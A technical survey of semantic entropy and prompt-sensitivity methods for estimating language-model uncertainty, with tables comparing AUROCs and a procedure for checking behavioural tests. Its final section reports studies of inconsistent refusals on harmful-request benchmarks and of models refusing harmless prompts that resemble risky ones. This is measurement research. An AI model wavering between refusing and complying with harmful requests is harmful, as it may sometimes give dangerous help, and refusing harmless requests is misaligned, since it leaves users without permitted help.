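A score that detects errors well can therefore depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Part of the spread in stated confidence arose because some prompts asked for a number and others for a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to a number.

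A score can look robust on this measure just because it varies little. A score that was always 0.5 would be perfectly robust but useless. Platt scaling adjusts the answer probability with two constants fitted to graded answers. This normally keeps the scores in the same order, but here it squeezed a range of 0.20 into 0.04, which is the main reason the scaled score looks more robust. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues found that it was also worse than random scores at giving different confidence to answers with different meanings. A better test for semantic entropy would compare how it ranks the same set of questions under two wordings.

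They left out semantic entropy and other consistency-based methods because their own metrics already require several responses. Semantic entropy might be more robust than P(True), since it doesn't depend on a second prompt that asks the model to judge its answer. It could also be less robust, because it is sensitive to answer length.

Semantic entropy can also stay the same across wordings when the answers change. In the earlier example, two wordings each strongly favour a different answer but have the same semantic entropy. A researcher therefore has to compare both the answers and the scores across wordings.

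One suitable approach is to measure within-prompt variation on the same question before and after changing the prompt. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) does this for instructions added to a prompt. It defines semantic variation as one minus the average embedding similarity of repeated answers, subtracts the unmodified prompt's value from the modified prompt's, and treats this difference separately from the change in entropy. Because each question is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between questions aren't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

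### Differences between models

There is little evidence on whether uncertain models are also inconsistent. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues report weak consistency across paraphrases for six of the seven models they tested. The exception was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which also had the lowest average entropy, at 0.29 nats.

That fits a positive relationship across models, but it rests on one model, Qwen, which differs from the others in several ways. The other six are closely related, since four are Pythia and GPT-J models trained on the same text collection and the two Dolly models are further-trained versions of Pythia. Lower entropy didn't reliably bring consistency, as the larger Dolly model averaged only 0.53 nats of entropy and was still among the inconsistent ones. Qwen was consistent but not accurate. It gave most of its answers with over 95% confidence but got only 33%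 of them right.

The nearly random models fit the earlier point that greedy answers can flip even when the underlying distributions hardly differ. The smallest Pythia model has an average entropy of 1.34 out of a possible 1.39 nats, so disagreement between prompts can be at most 0.05 nats, yet its answers were inconsistent. Theory predicts most clearly for models like this that high semantic entropy and frequent greedy flips go together, and the results match. But semantic entropy is also least useful here, because a tester can already see from the accuracy that the model is guessing.

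In the bird flu study, GPT-5 scored lower than the other model on both measures, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *Artificial Hivemind* tested 42 models, which would be enough for a meaningful correlation across models, but it gives only averages over all of them when comparing paraphrases.

Larger models are not always more stable when prompts are reworded. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and 70B on moral dilemmas in five paraphrases and 14 languages, and found the 70B model more consistent. Average agreement between paraphrases was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By contrast, Chatterjee and colleagues found that the 7B version of OLMo was more sensitive than the 1B version on MMLU, and that Llama 2 13B was not always less sensitive than Llama 2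 7B. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other outright. These are all older models.

### Differences between tasks and types of change

The effect of rewording a prompt depends strongly on what changes and on the kind of answer requested. The table gives the lowest and highest POSIX values among the eight models.

| Type of change | MMLU (multiple choice) | Alpaca (open-ended) |
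|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.07–0.53 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Different template | 0.81–1.67 | 0.12–0.37 |
| Paraphrase | 0.11–0.83 | 0.24–0.66 |

An index of 1 means that the probability per token typically changes by a factor of about 2.7, and an index of 0.1 means a change of about 11%. The template mattered far more than the wording for multiple-choice questions, but paraphrasing usually had the largest effect for open-ended instructions. Some of the template effect on MMLU may come only from differences in the form of the reply. The index compares the probabilities of strings, so it rises if one template leads to "B" and another to "(B)". Semantic entropy ignores that difference if the clustering works.

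Semantic entropy could still correlate with the effect of each type of prompt change separately. But the same entropy value would correspond to a large shift for one type and a small shift for another, so a threshold that works for paraphrases might fail for templates.

Adding a worked example to the prompt can also lower the index, so a correlation measured without examples may not hold once they are added, even for the same model and questions. For the base Mistral model on MMLU, one example reduced the index for template changes from 1.22 to 0.20, but for the instruction-trained version only from 1.46 to 1.39. For paraphrases, one example reduced the index for the base Llama 2 model from 0.16 to 0.04. Second and third examples usually made little further difference.

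The newer results also vary by model, though the differences are small. In the bird flu study, GPT-5's answers were least consistent when it was told to think step by step, and Gemini's when it was told to infer the answer intuitively from past cases. The average scores for the five instructions ranged from 0.955 to 0.966 for GPT-5 and from 0.961 to 0.970 for Gemini. If such small differences are typical of current models, a study will need many more than 15 questions to find out which questions rewording affects and whether semantic entropy could have predicted them.

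## Does varying the prompt while sampling give a better estimate of uncertainty?

Varying the prompt often gives a better estimate when a tester can collect only a few answers per question, but most of the evidence comes from old models. A larger study from 2026 found that paraphrasing made wrong answers slightly harder to detect. Sampling one wording repeatedly can't show whether the answer changes with the wording, so the proposal is to spread the samples over several wordings and measure the variation in the pooled answers. In the earlier example, the model strongly favours a different answer under each of two wordings, so entropy is low for each wording but high for the pooled answers.

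### Pooling answers from several paraphrases

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, treat prompt sensitivity as a generalisation error. The right answer depends on what a question means, but a model learns from sequences of tokens and may fit particular phrasings too closely. Its answers to any one phrasing then partly reflect accidents of the training data. They define the model's answer distribution for a question as the average over the question's wordings, which is the same pooled distribution as in the entropy decomposition. They use a theorem from ergodic theory to argue that sampling wordings at random converges on this average, though the law of large numbers gives the same result. Their assumption that every wording counts equally matters more. Users prefer some wordings to others, and an awkward paraphrase may be a poor guide to how a model handles a clear question.

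In practice they take several paraphrases of a question and sample one or more answers to each. For "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", one paraphrase is "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They tested GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real search queries). They kept the total at six or twelve answers per question and varied only the number of paraphrases they sampled from. The table gives AUROCs.

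| Wordings × answers to each | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | Embedding variance, TriviaQA | Embedding variance, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.756 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.796 | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.803 | 0.620 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.801 | 0.611 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
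| 2 × 6 | 0.812 | 0.611 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.821 | 0.626 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.831 | 0.624 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.820 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers, each to a different wording of the prompt, estimated uncertainty about as well as twelve answers to one wording. Varying the wording raised semantic entropy's score by 0.03 to 0.05 on TriviaQA but by only about 0.02 on Natural Questions, where the measure was not much better than chance to begin with.

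Cox and colleagues compared paraphrasing with adding irrelevant tokens, changing the system message (the standing instruction to the model) and picking temperatures at random. Paraphrasing improved AUROC most and did not lower accuracy. Raising the temperature can also improve AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate in their tests. The baseline was six answers to one randomly chosen paraphrase, so the comparison doesn't show how much paraphrasing improves on sampling the original wording.

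### Allowing for degrees of similarity

The plain entropy decomposition puts each answer in exactly one cluster. If one wording always produces "1 October 1998" and another always produces "1998", between-prompt disagreement is therefore 0.69 nats, the same as if the answers contradicted each other. Cox and colleagues therefore represent each answer as a vector and measure the variance of the vectors, which also splits into two parts:

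$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_p n_s}\sum_{w,j}\lVert y_{wj}-\bar{y}\rVert^2}_{\text{total } U_t} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_p n_s}\sum_{w,j}\lVert y_{wj}-\bar{y}_w\rVert^2}_{\text{within prompts } U_a} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{w}\lVert \bar{y}_w-\bar{y}\rVert^2}_{\text{between prompts } U_e}$$

Here $y_{wj}$ is answer $j$ to wording $w$, $\bar{y}_w$ is the average for that wording and $\bar{y}$ the overall average, with $n_p$ wordings and $n_s$ answers to each. If the vectors for the two dates have a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the between-prompt part is 0.025. For two unrelated answers with a similarity of 0.2, it is 0.40. (In the experiments, the vectors came from a graph of how similar the answers to each question were to one another.)

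Changing the uncertainty measure can improve AUROC more than varying the prompt. On Natural Questions, with six answers to one wording of each question, replacing semantic entropy with embedding variance raises AUROC by 0.066. Keeping semantic entropy but spreading the six answers over six wordings raises it by 0.018. On TriviaQA, varying the wording helps more, with a gain of 0.047 compared with 0.034 from changing the measure.

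### How much of the variation comes from the wording?

Cox and colleagues divided the between-prompt variance by the total variance to estimate the share of uncertainty due to prompt sensitivity. They calculated this share for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, with twelve answers per question at a temperature of 0.6.

| Wordings × answers to each | Expected if wording has no effect | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
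|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The second column is not zero because the averages of small groups of answers differ by chance. Cox and colleagues give this baseline as $1/n_s$. The shares should be compared with this baseline, so the 53% in the last row is evidence of only a small effect.

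They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model, but the formula may exaggerate the difference. To avoid dividing by zero, they add a small constant $\epsilon$:

$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

If all twelve answers are the same, both variances are zero and $\rho$ is 0.5, even though the wording made no difference. The published figures appear to be averages over questions. If half the questions had identical answers and wording had no effect on the rest, the average with two wordings would be about 33%, close to the base model's 34.0% on TriviaQA. A chat model that gives identical answers more often would have a higher average for that reason alone.

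With six wordings, the baseline is also 50%, so the constant can't cause this problem. The gap between the two models is only about 1 point, compared with 4 to 7 points with two wordings. But a real difference would also be harder to see with six wordings, because two answers per wording leave a lot of noise.

The AUROCs are better evidence that the chat model's uncertainty depends on wording. Going from one wording to six raised the AUROC of embedding variance from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. For the base model, it rose by less than 0.01 on both datasets.

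### Measuring the effect of a changed prompt on one answer

Instead of generating answers to every wording, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, keep the model's original answer and measure how its token probabilities change when the prompt changes. The method has three steps:

1. Generate one answer with greedy decoding and record the model's probabilities at each token.
2. Change the prompt without changing its meaning, attach the same answer and run the model over the text once to get the new probabilities.
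3. Measure the distance between the two distributions at each token, and average over tokens and changed prompts.

The score is

$$U_{\text{ESI}} = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\alpha_t\, D_H(p_t^{(l)}, p_t), \qquad D_H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i})^2}$$

for $L$ changed prompts and an answer of $N$ tokens. $p_t$ is the original distribution at token $t$ and $p_t^{(l)}$ the distribution after change $l$. The distance $D_H$, named after the mathematician Ernst Hellinger, runs from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha_t$ is the entropy of the original distribution, which reduces the influence of tokens such as function words.

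This weight can also make a reversal by a confident model score lower than a moderate shift by an uncertain one, although such reversals are part of the reason to vary the prompt. If a rewording moves the probability of a one-token answer from 80% to 40%, with only one alternative answer, the distance is 0.30 and the weighted score is 0.15. If it moves the probability from 98% to 2%, the distance is 0.85, but the weighted score is only 0.08 because the original entropy was so low.

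Li, Li and colleagues varied the prompt in two ways. They used either five paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V2.5 or ten copies of the prompt with one letter deleted from about 30% of the words. The table gives AUROCs averaged over Llama 2 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | ESI with deleted letters | ESI with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.709 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
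| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
| CoQA | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| AmbigQA | 0.729 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.630 | 0.687 | 0.693 |

ESI with paraphrases beat semantic entropy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.13. The large gain on TruthfulQA fits the idea that changing the prompt can expose errors that a model repeats under one wording. Part of the advantage may come from ESI's direct use of token probabilities. The comparison also used the 2023 version of semantic entropy, which its developers later improved. The average gain over the strongest competing method, which like semantic entropy samples answers to a single prompt, was 0.01 to 0.04.

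### Working backwards from answers to questions

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, compare two sets of similarities, those among the reworded questions and those among their answers. They turn each set into a table of probabilities for moving from one item to another, with similar items more likely:

$$P_x[i,j] = \frac{a(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_k a(x_i,x_k)}, \qquad P_y[i,j] = \frac{a(y_i,y_j)}{\sum_k a(y_i,y_k)}$$

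$$r_i = (P_y P_x)[i,i], \qquad \text{Inv-Entropy} = -\sum_i r_i \log r_i$$

Here $a$ is a similarity score, $x_i$ a wording and $y_i$ its answer. $r_i$ is the probability of returning to wording $i$ after moving first to a wording with a similar answer and then to one with a similar question. Song and colleagues interpret this as the probability of a question given its answer, hence "inverse". They repeat the calculation with different combinations of sampled answers and average the results.

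Suppose there are ten wordings, and each has a 12% chance of moving to itself and an equal chance of moving to each of the others. The score is 2.30 if all the answers agree and 2.54 if they have nothing in common. If the wordings were all equally similar, every $r_i$ would be 0.1 and the score would be 2.30 whatever the answers were. The score is therefore useful only if the paraphrases differ noticeably under the similarity measure it uses.

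That may help explain why a less careful way of changing the question, a genetic algorithm, worked better. The algorithm replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes some, and recombines the results. It gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on the three datasets and two models where Song and colleagues compared them. But in their example, a question about which "golfer" won two championships turns into one about a "driver" or a "medalist", so a change in the answer is no longer clear evidence of sensitivity to wording.

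Their main comparison used five GPT-3.5 answers to each of ten wordings of a question, the original and nine paraphrases by ChatGPT. The table gives AUROCs. The third column shows the best result among six other scores that don't use reworded questions.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best other score | Inv-Entropy, one answer per wording | Inv-Entropy, five answers per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
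| TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.788 |
| SciQ | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.703 |
| MMLU | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.695 |

The full method beats semantic entropy in every comparison, but better uncertainty scores computed from a single wording of the prompt close much of the gap. The full method leads the best of these scores by more than 0.06 only on MMLU, and most of the figures have a standard deviation of about 0.05.

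Semantic entropy also did unusually badly on TriviaQA. Its score of 0.579 appears again in another of the paper's comparisons, as the result for a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, semantic entropy scored 0.700 and Inv-Entropy 0.827 with a different embedding model, so the gap was 0.13 instead of 0.21. Kernel Language Entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five datasets. Results so consistently below chance suggest that the sign of its scores was reversed, which is a reason for caution about the other baselines too.

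### Comparing the answers with the prompt

Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, also varies the prompt but measures how far the answers lie from the prompts. The method splits both into sentences, embeds the sentences and clusters them together into topics. The main score is

$$S_H = \frac{0.7\,D_{JS} + 0.3\,W}{H(P)}$$

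$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the mix of topics in each prompt with the mix in its answers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn the cloud of prompt embeddings into the cloud of answer embeddings. $H(P)$ is the entropy of the topics in the prompts.

Halperin tested seven prompts on GPT-4o, with ten paraphrases of each and four answers per paraphrase. In one set of three prompts, his score rose as he had predicted, from 0.29 for a factual summary about the Hubble telescope to 0.33 for an interpretation of *Hamlet* and 0.59 for an invented ethical dilemma. Semantic entropy for the original wordings was 2.22, 0.85 and 1.95 bits, which doesn't follow that order. Halperin takes this as a weakness of semantic entropy, but the answers had no correctness labels, so the test can't show which score detects errors better. His version of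 semantic entropy also clusters individual sentences, so an answer that covers several topics scores high even if the model gives it every time.

A prompt asking the model to invent a link between quantum chromodynamics and Baroque music had the lowest divergence score, 0.11. Halperin concludes that the score measures stability rather than truth. Varying the wording didn't expose the fabrication because the model responded to every version in much the same way.

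His figures also give a little direct evidence about whether semantic entropy itself changes with wording. For the *Hamlet* prompt, it was 0.85 bits with the original wording and averaged 1.90 bits over the paraphrases. For the Baroque music prompt, the values were 0.63 and 1.69 bits. With only four answers per wording, chance could account for part of these differences.

### When paraphrasing does no better than resampling

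Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, testing 16 models on six benchmarks. They compared agreement among repeated answers to one prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and their own measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3). For C3, they add a neutral sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For example, before a question about which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release a record in any year of their career.

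They sample 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with added sentences, then compute

$$C3 = 1 - \tilde{D}\left(P(Y \mid x),\, P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\right)$$

where the first distribution is for the original prompt, the second is pooled over the added sentences $\mathcal{E}$, and $\tilde{D}$ is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

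| Benchmark | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Changed contexts (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (elementary mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics questions | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Paraphrasing the prompt did worse than resampling on all six benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.03. On the statistics questions, it did worse for 14 of the 16 models. The measures did not include semantic entropy, but agreement between repeated answers is closely related to it.

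Wu and colleagues blame paraphrases that change the meaning of the question. That is plausible, since Li, Li and colleagues also found that paraphrases from a weaker model worked slightly less well. But the conflict with Cox and colleagues' results could have other explanations. With 30 answers, resampling already measures within-prompt uncertainty fairly precisely, so there is less to gain from new wordings than with six. Agreement across paraphrases may also be a better guide to the model's knowledge of the question than to its answer for the original wording.

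C3 adds sentences to the prompt without rewriting the question, and these did not systematically raise or lower accuracy on the statistics questions. It outperforms resampling by 0.04 on average, though it did worse for 4 of the 16 models on the statistics questions. C3 also uses twice as many answers, but that probably explains little of the difference, since Wu and colleagues found that the results changed little after about 20 samples.

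In theory, C3 measures only disagreement between prompts, so a model that guesses the same way in every context should get a perfect score. But two samples of varied answers also differ by chance. With exact matching, two sets of 30 answers drawn from the same ten equally likely options have an average squared distance of 0.06, while the distance is zero if every answer in both sets is the same. Unless the estimator corrects for this, C3 also partly measures within-prompt uncertainty, which may be part of why it works.

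### Costs and drawbacks

Varying the prompt need not require more answers. Cox and colleagues used the same six or twelve answers in every arrangement, so the only extra work was writing the paraphrases. The other methods that sample new answers need many more: 40 per question for Halperin's metrics, 50 for Inv-Entropy and 60 for C3. ESI generates only one answer and then runs the model over existing text, which is fast. When it varied the prompt by deleting letters, it took 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per question on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.24 to 0.40 for semantic entropy. Those times don't include paraphrasing, which needs a capable second model.

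Checking the paraphrases takes extra work, but it is needed because a paraphrase that changes the right answer creates false uncertainty, as it does in a consistency test. Li, Li and colleagues found that ESI's performance fell sharply when they replaced a word with its antonym. Their automatic judges accepted over 90% of the ordinary changes, but some changes may still have altered the question.

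A pooled score also no longer describes the prompt the user typed. The model may answer the user's clear question correctly almost every time but get three clumsy paraphrases of it wrong. The pooled entropy would then be high, and a system that withheld uncertain answers would withhold a good one. The pooled entropy can also be low when the user's own wording leads the model to a wrong answer, if the other wordings produce a large majority for the right one.

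### Choosing how to sample

When a prompt will stay fixed, such as an instruction built into a product, sampling that exact prompt repeatedly is the right choice. This estimates how much the replies will vary in use, and including answers to other wordings would make the estimate less accurate.

Pooling answers over several checked wordings makes more sense if the aim is to find out whether a model can answer a question correctly however people ask it. When the number of samples is limited, taking one answer to each of many wordings works well, but separating the effect of the wording from sampling noise still takes several answers to each.

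To test the effect of one particular change, such as a new template or added context, the tester should sample the prompt with and without it and compare the two distributions. ESI suits the narrower purpose of checking one answer quickly when token probabilities are available.

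## How can semantic entropy be used to check a behavioural test?

When a model changes some of its answers in a behavioural test, a tester can check each question's semantic entropy to see whether the model was uncertain about those answers. Suppose a test rewords 200 questions and a model changes its answer on 40 of them. The model may have been undecided on those 40, or the test may have caused the changes through faulty paraphrases, scoring software that misread a format, or an inconsistent judge. If semantic entropy is high on the same 40 questions, the model's uncertainty becomes the more likely explanation. Nobody appears to have published the complete check, but existing studies supply most of its parts.

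### The procedure

An open-weight model is the best place to start, because its weights stay the same, the tester controls the decoding and token probabilities are available. The check has six steps:

1. Choose the items before seeing any results: at least 200 questions, with about ten checked paraphrases of each and the same answer format throughout.
2. Collect one greedy answer to each wording, and record the share of paraphrases whose answer differs in meaning from the answer to the original.
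3. Run the original wording with greedy decoding several more times, to see how often the answer changes when the prompt doesn't.
4. In a separate run, sample at least ten answers to the original wording at a temperature of 1 and compute semantic entropy.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the flip rate across items, separately for each model.
6. Put an interval around the correlation, and repeat the calculation with controls for difficulty and answer length.

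The figure of ten paraphrases comes from Kim and colleagues, whose error labels had mostly stopped changing by that point. They recommend plotting how the labels change as paraphrases are added, which is sensible because a label that looks stable can still change with more paraphrases. If one wording in ten changes the answer, a set of ten paraphrases will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

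Step 3 is needed because greedy decoding isn't fully deterministic in practice. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The variation probably comes from small rounding differences when the hardware processes prompts in batches.

The confidence interval should reflect the number of questions, not the number of sampled answers. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related observations as independent. Ten answers to the same question are related. With 200 questions, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.51. Counting each question's ten answers as separate observations would shrink it to 0.36 to 0.44 without adding information about any other questions.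 Resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, avoids this.

Difficulty needs a control because hard questions may raise both scores. The usual tool is a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is semantic entropy, $y$ is the flip rate and $z$ is difficulty. If semantic entropy and the flip rate correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with difficulty at 0.60, their partial correlation controlling for difficulty is only 0.22. The best measure of difficulty is probably the error rate of other models on the same question, because the same model's errors in the entropy samples would share noise with semantic entropy. Answer length also needs to be controlled for, since long answers are more likely to fail the entailment test and can raise both semantic entropy and the flip rate.

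### Circularity

The main mistake is computing the test score and the semantic entropy from the same answers. With two possible answers, the share of the more common one determines the entropy. A majority share of 0.6 gives 0.67 nats, and 0.9 gives 0.33. The rank correlation between majority share and entropy is then exactly −1 whatever the model does, so it can't support or undermine the test. With three answers, the link is looser but still strong. A majority share of 0.6 allows any entropy between 0.67 and 0.95 nats.

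*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, calls this circular analysis or "double dipping", which means using the same data first to define the variables and then to draw inferences from them. Its example is a study that groups neurons by their initial activity and then tests whether the groups change differently. The neurons with low initial activity seem to become more active, but this can happen by chance alone, because some of them were low only at the first measurement.

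Chance can mislead a tester who checks only the items that a behavioural test has flagged. Suppose the test uses ten paraphrases of each question, and each paraphrase has a 20% chance of changing the answer. For some questions, five of the ten will change the answer by chance, and the test will flag those questions as very unstable. With new paraphrases, the average rate of changed answers for those questions would fall back to about 20%. The tester should therefore check all the items.

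Even with fresh samples, semantic entropy and the flip rate can still be linked if the same classifier groups the answers for both. If it treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers in both runs, both scores rise for that question. A fixed answer format reduces this problem. The tester can also have a person group the answers for one of the scores, at least on a subset of the items.

### How noise weakens the correlation

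Separate samples remove the artificial link, but noise still lowers the correlation. How much depends on each score's reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as about 0.52.

The tester can estimate reliability by splitting each item's samples into two halves, computing the score from each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Each half has only half the data, so a correlation of $r$ between halves implies a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full set. Yagubyan (2026) ran each of 19 tasks ten times per model and reports, in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, a split-half reliability of 0.66 for one consistency score. If both measures in a check had a reliability of 0.66, even a perfect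 underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.66.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation but widens the interval. With the reliabilities above, 0.40 becomes 0.62, and the interval of 0.28 to 0.51 becomes 0.43 to 0.79. This interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the reliabilities. Collecting more samples is better where the budget allows, and tripling them would raise a reliability of 0.6 to about 0.82.

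Noise in the control has the opposite effect. If the difficulty scores are imprecise, the partial correlation removes only part of the effect of difficulty, and the remaining correlation looks too strong.

### Reading the four outcomes

For a single item, semantic entropy can be high or low, and the behaviour can be stable or unstable. Both measures are continuous, so the tester has to choose the cut-offs in advance.

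| | Same answer across wordings | Answer changes with wording |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | Greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty, or the clustering splits equivalent answers | The model's uncertainty probably explains the changes |
| **Low entropy** | The model holds to one answer, which may be right or wrong | The wording itself determines the answer, or the test has a fault |

Semantic entropy supports the behavioural test most strongly when entropy is high and the answer changes between paraphrases. One such item is weak evidence, though, because a hard question can also happen to have a faulty paraphrase. If entropy is high but the answer stays the same, the test's settings may not reflect what users see, since those who receive sampled answers may get several different ones.

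A model that gives a stable answer with low entropy may still be inaccurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that went with a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. The models repeated their most common answer at rates 39 and 53 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Part of that gap may come from the task, since several emojis can suit the same tweet.

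When a model's answers change with the wording but entropy is low, the model may be sure of a different answer under each wording, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 98%. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the test is at fault. This kind of instability is arguably the most serious, because resampling the original prompt can't reveal it.

More sampling can usually show whether an effect is real or comes from a fault in the test. Suppose a model answers Canberra to seven of ten paraphrases and Sydney to the other three, but answers Canberra in all ten samples of the original wording. The tester should then sample each of the three Sydney paraphrases ten times. If the model answers Sydney nearly every time, and a person confirms that the paraphrases ask for Australia's capital, the instability is real. If one of them asks for the country's largest city, that paraphrase is at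 fault. If the samples divide evenly between Canberra and Sydney, the model is uncertain under that wording though not under the original. If the answers are actually "Canberra, not Sydney", the scoring software has scored them incorrectly.

### Refusals

Safety tests often depend on a single response to each prompt, which makes refusal a good example. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

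Larsen never reworded a request, so the study measures repeatability. Its stability score is the share of a request's 20 responses that have the most common label, so it is closely related to discrete semantic entropy. One request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial compliances and 8 full compliances, which gives a stability score of 0.45 and an entropy over labels of 1.01 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. Computing entropy from these labels would not check the stability score, because it would use the same 20 responses.

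One of the study's findings has this problem. Requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70, which Larsen interprets as models wavering on borderline requests. But much of the correlation follows from how stability is calculated. The models refused most requests, and when most of the 20 responses to a request are refusals, each additional compliant response lowers the stability score.

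Some of the label changes also come from the judge. At a temperature of 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical responses inconsistently for nine of those requests. For Llama, this happened with only 1 of 643 such requests. Because a single odd label counts as a flip, a judge that mislabelled 1% of responses at random would make about 18% of requests flip at least once in 20 responses, even if the model never changed its decision. Real judge errors probably concentrate on borderline responses, so they would affect fewer requests.

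The choice of labels matters even more. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%. More than half of the flips were therefore between refusing and partly complying.

A semantic entropy check could help separate these causes. Identical texts belong in the same semantic cluster, so comparing clusters with labels would show where the judge gave them different labels. But ordinary clustering won't work for whole responses, because two compliant answers to the same request can contain different details and two refusals can give different reasons. The tester should instead ask the clustering model whether two responses make the same decision, and check some of its judgements by hand.

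Copyright requests show why the content of the responses is still worth checking. Larsen found 89% of them unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A model asked for a song's lyrics might always agree but invent different words each time. Clustering the responses by content would then give high entropy, while clustering them by whether the model agreed would give zero. This would suggest that the model is consistently willing to help but that its memory of the lyrics is uncertain.

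The other missing part is rewording the prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, wrote five variants of each and collected responses at a temperature of 0. They scored each refused prompt by comparing it with the five most similar prompts the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the threshold for confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

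This score combines differences in the prompts' token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity (how unexpected a text is to the model), so it can rise simply because the wording differs more. Although it uses token probabilities, it doesn't show how close the model came to the opposite decision. Paraphrases also needed an embedding similarity of only 0.60 to be accepted, so some may have changed the request.

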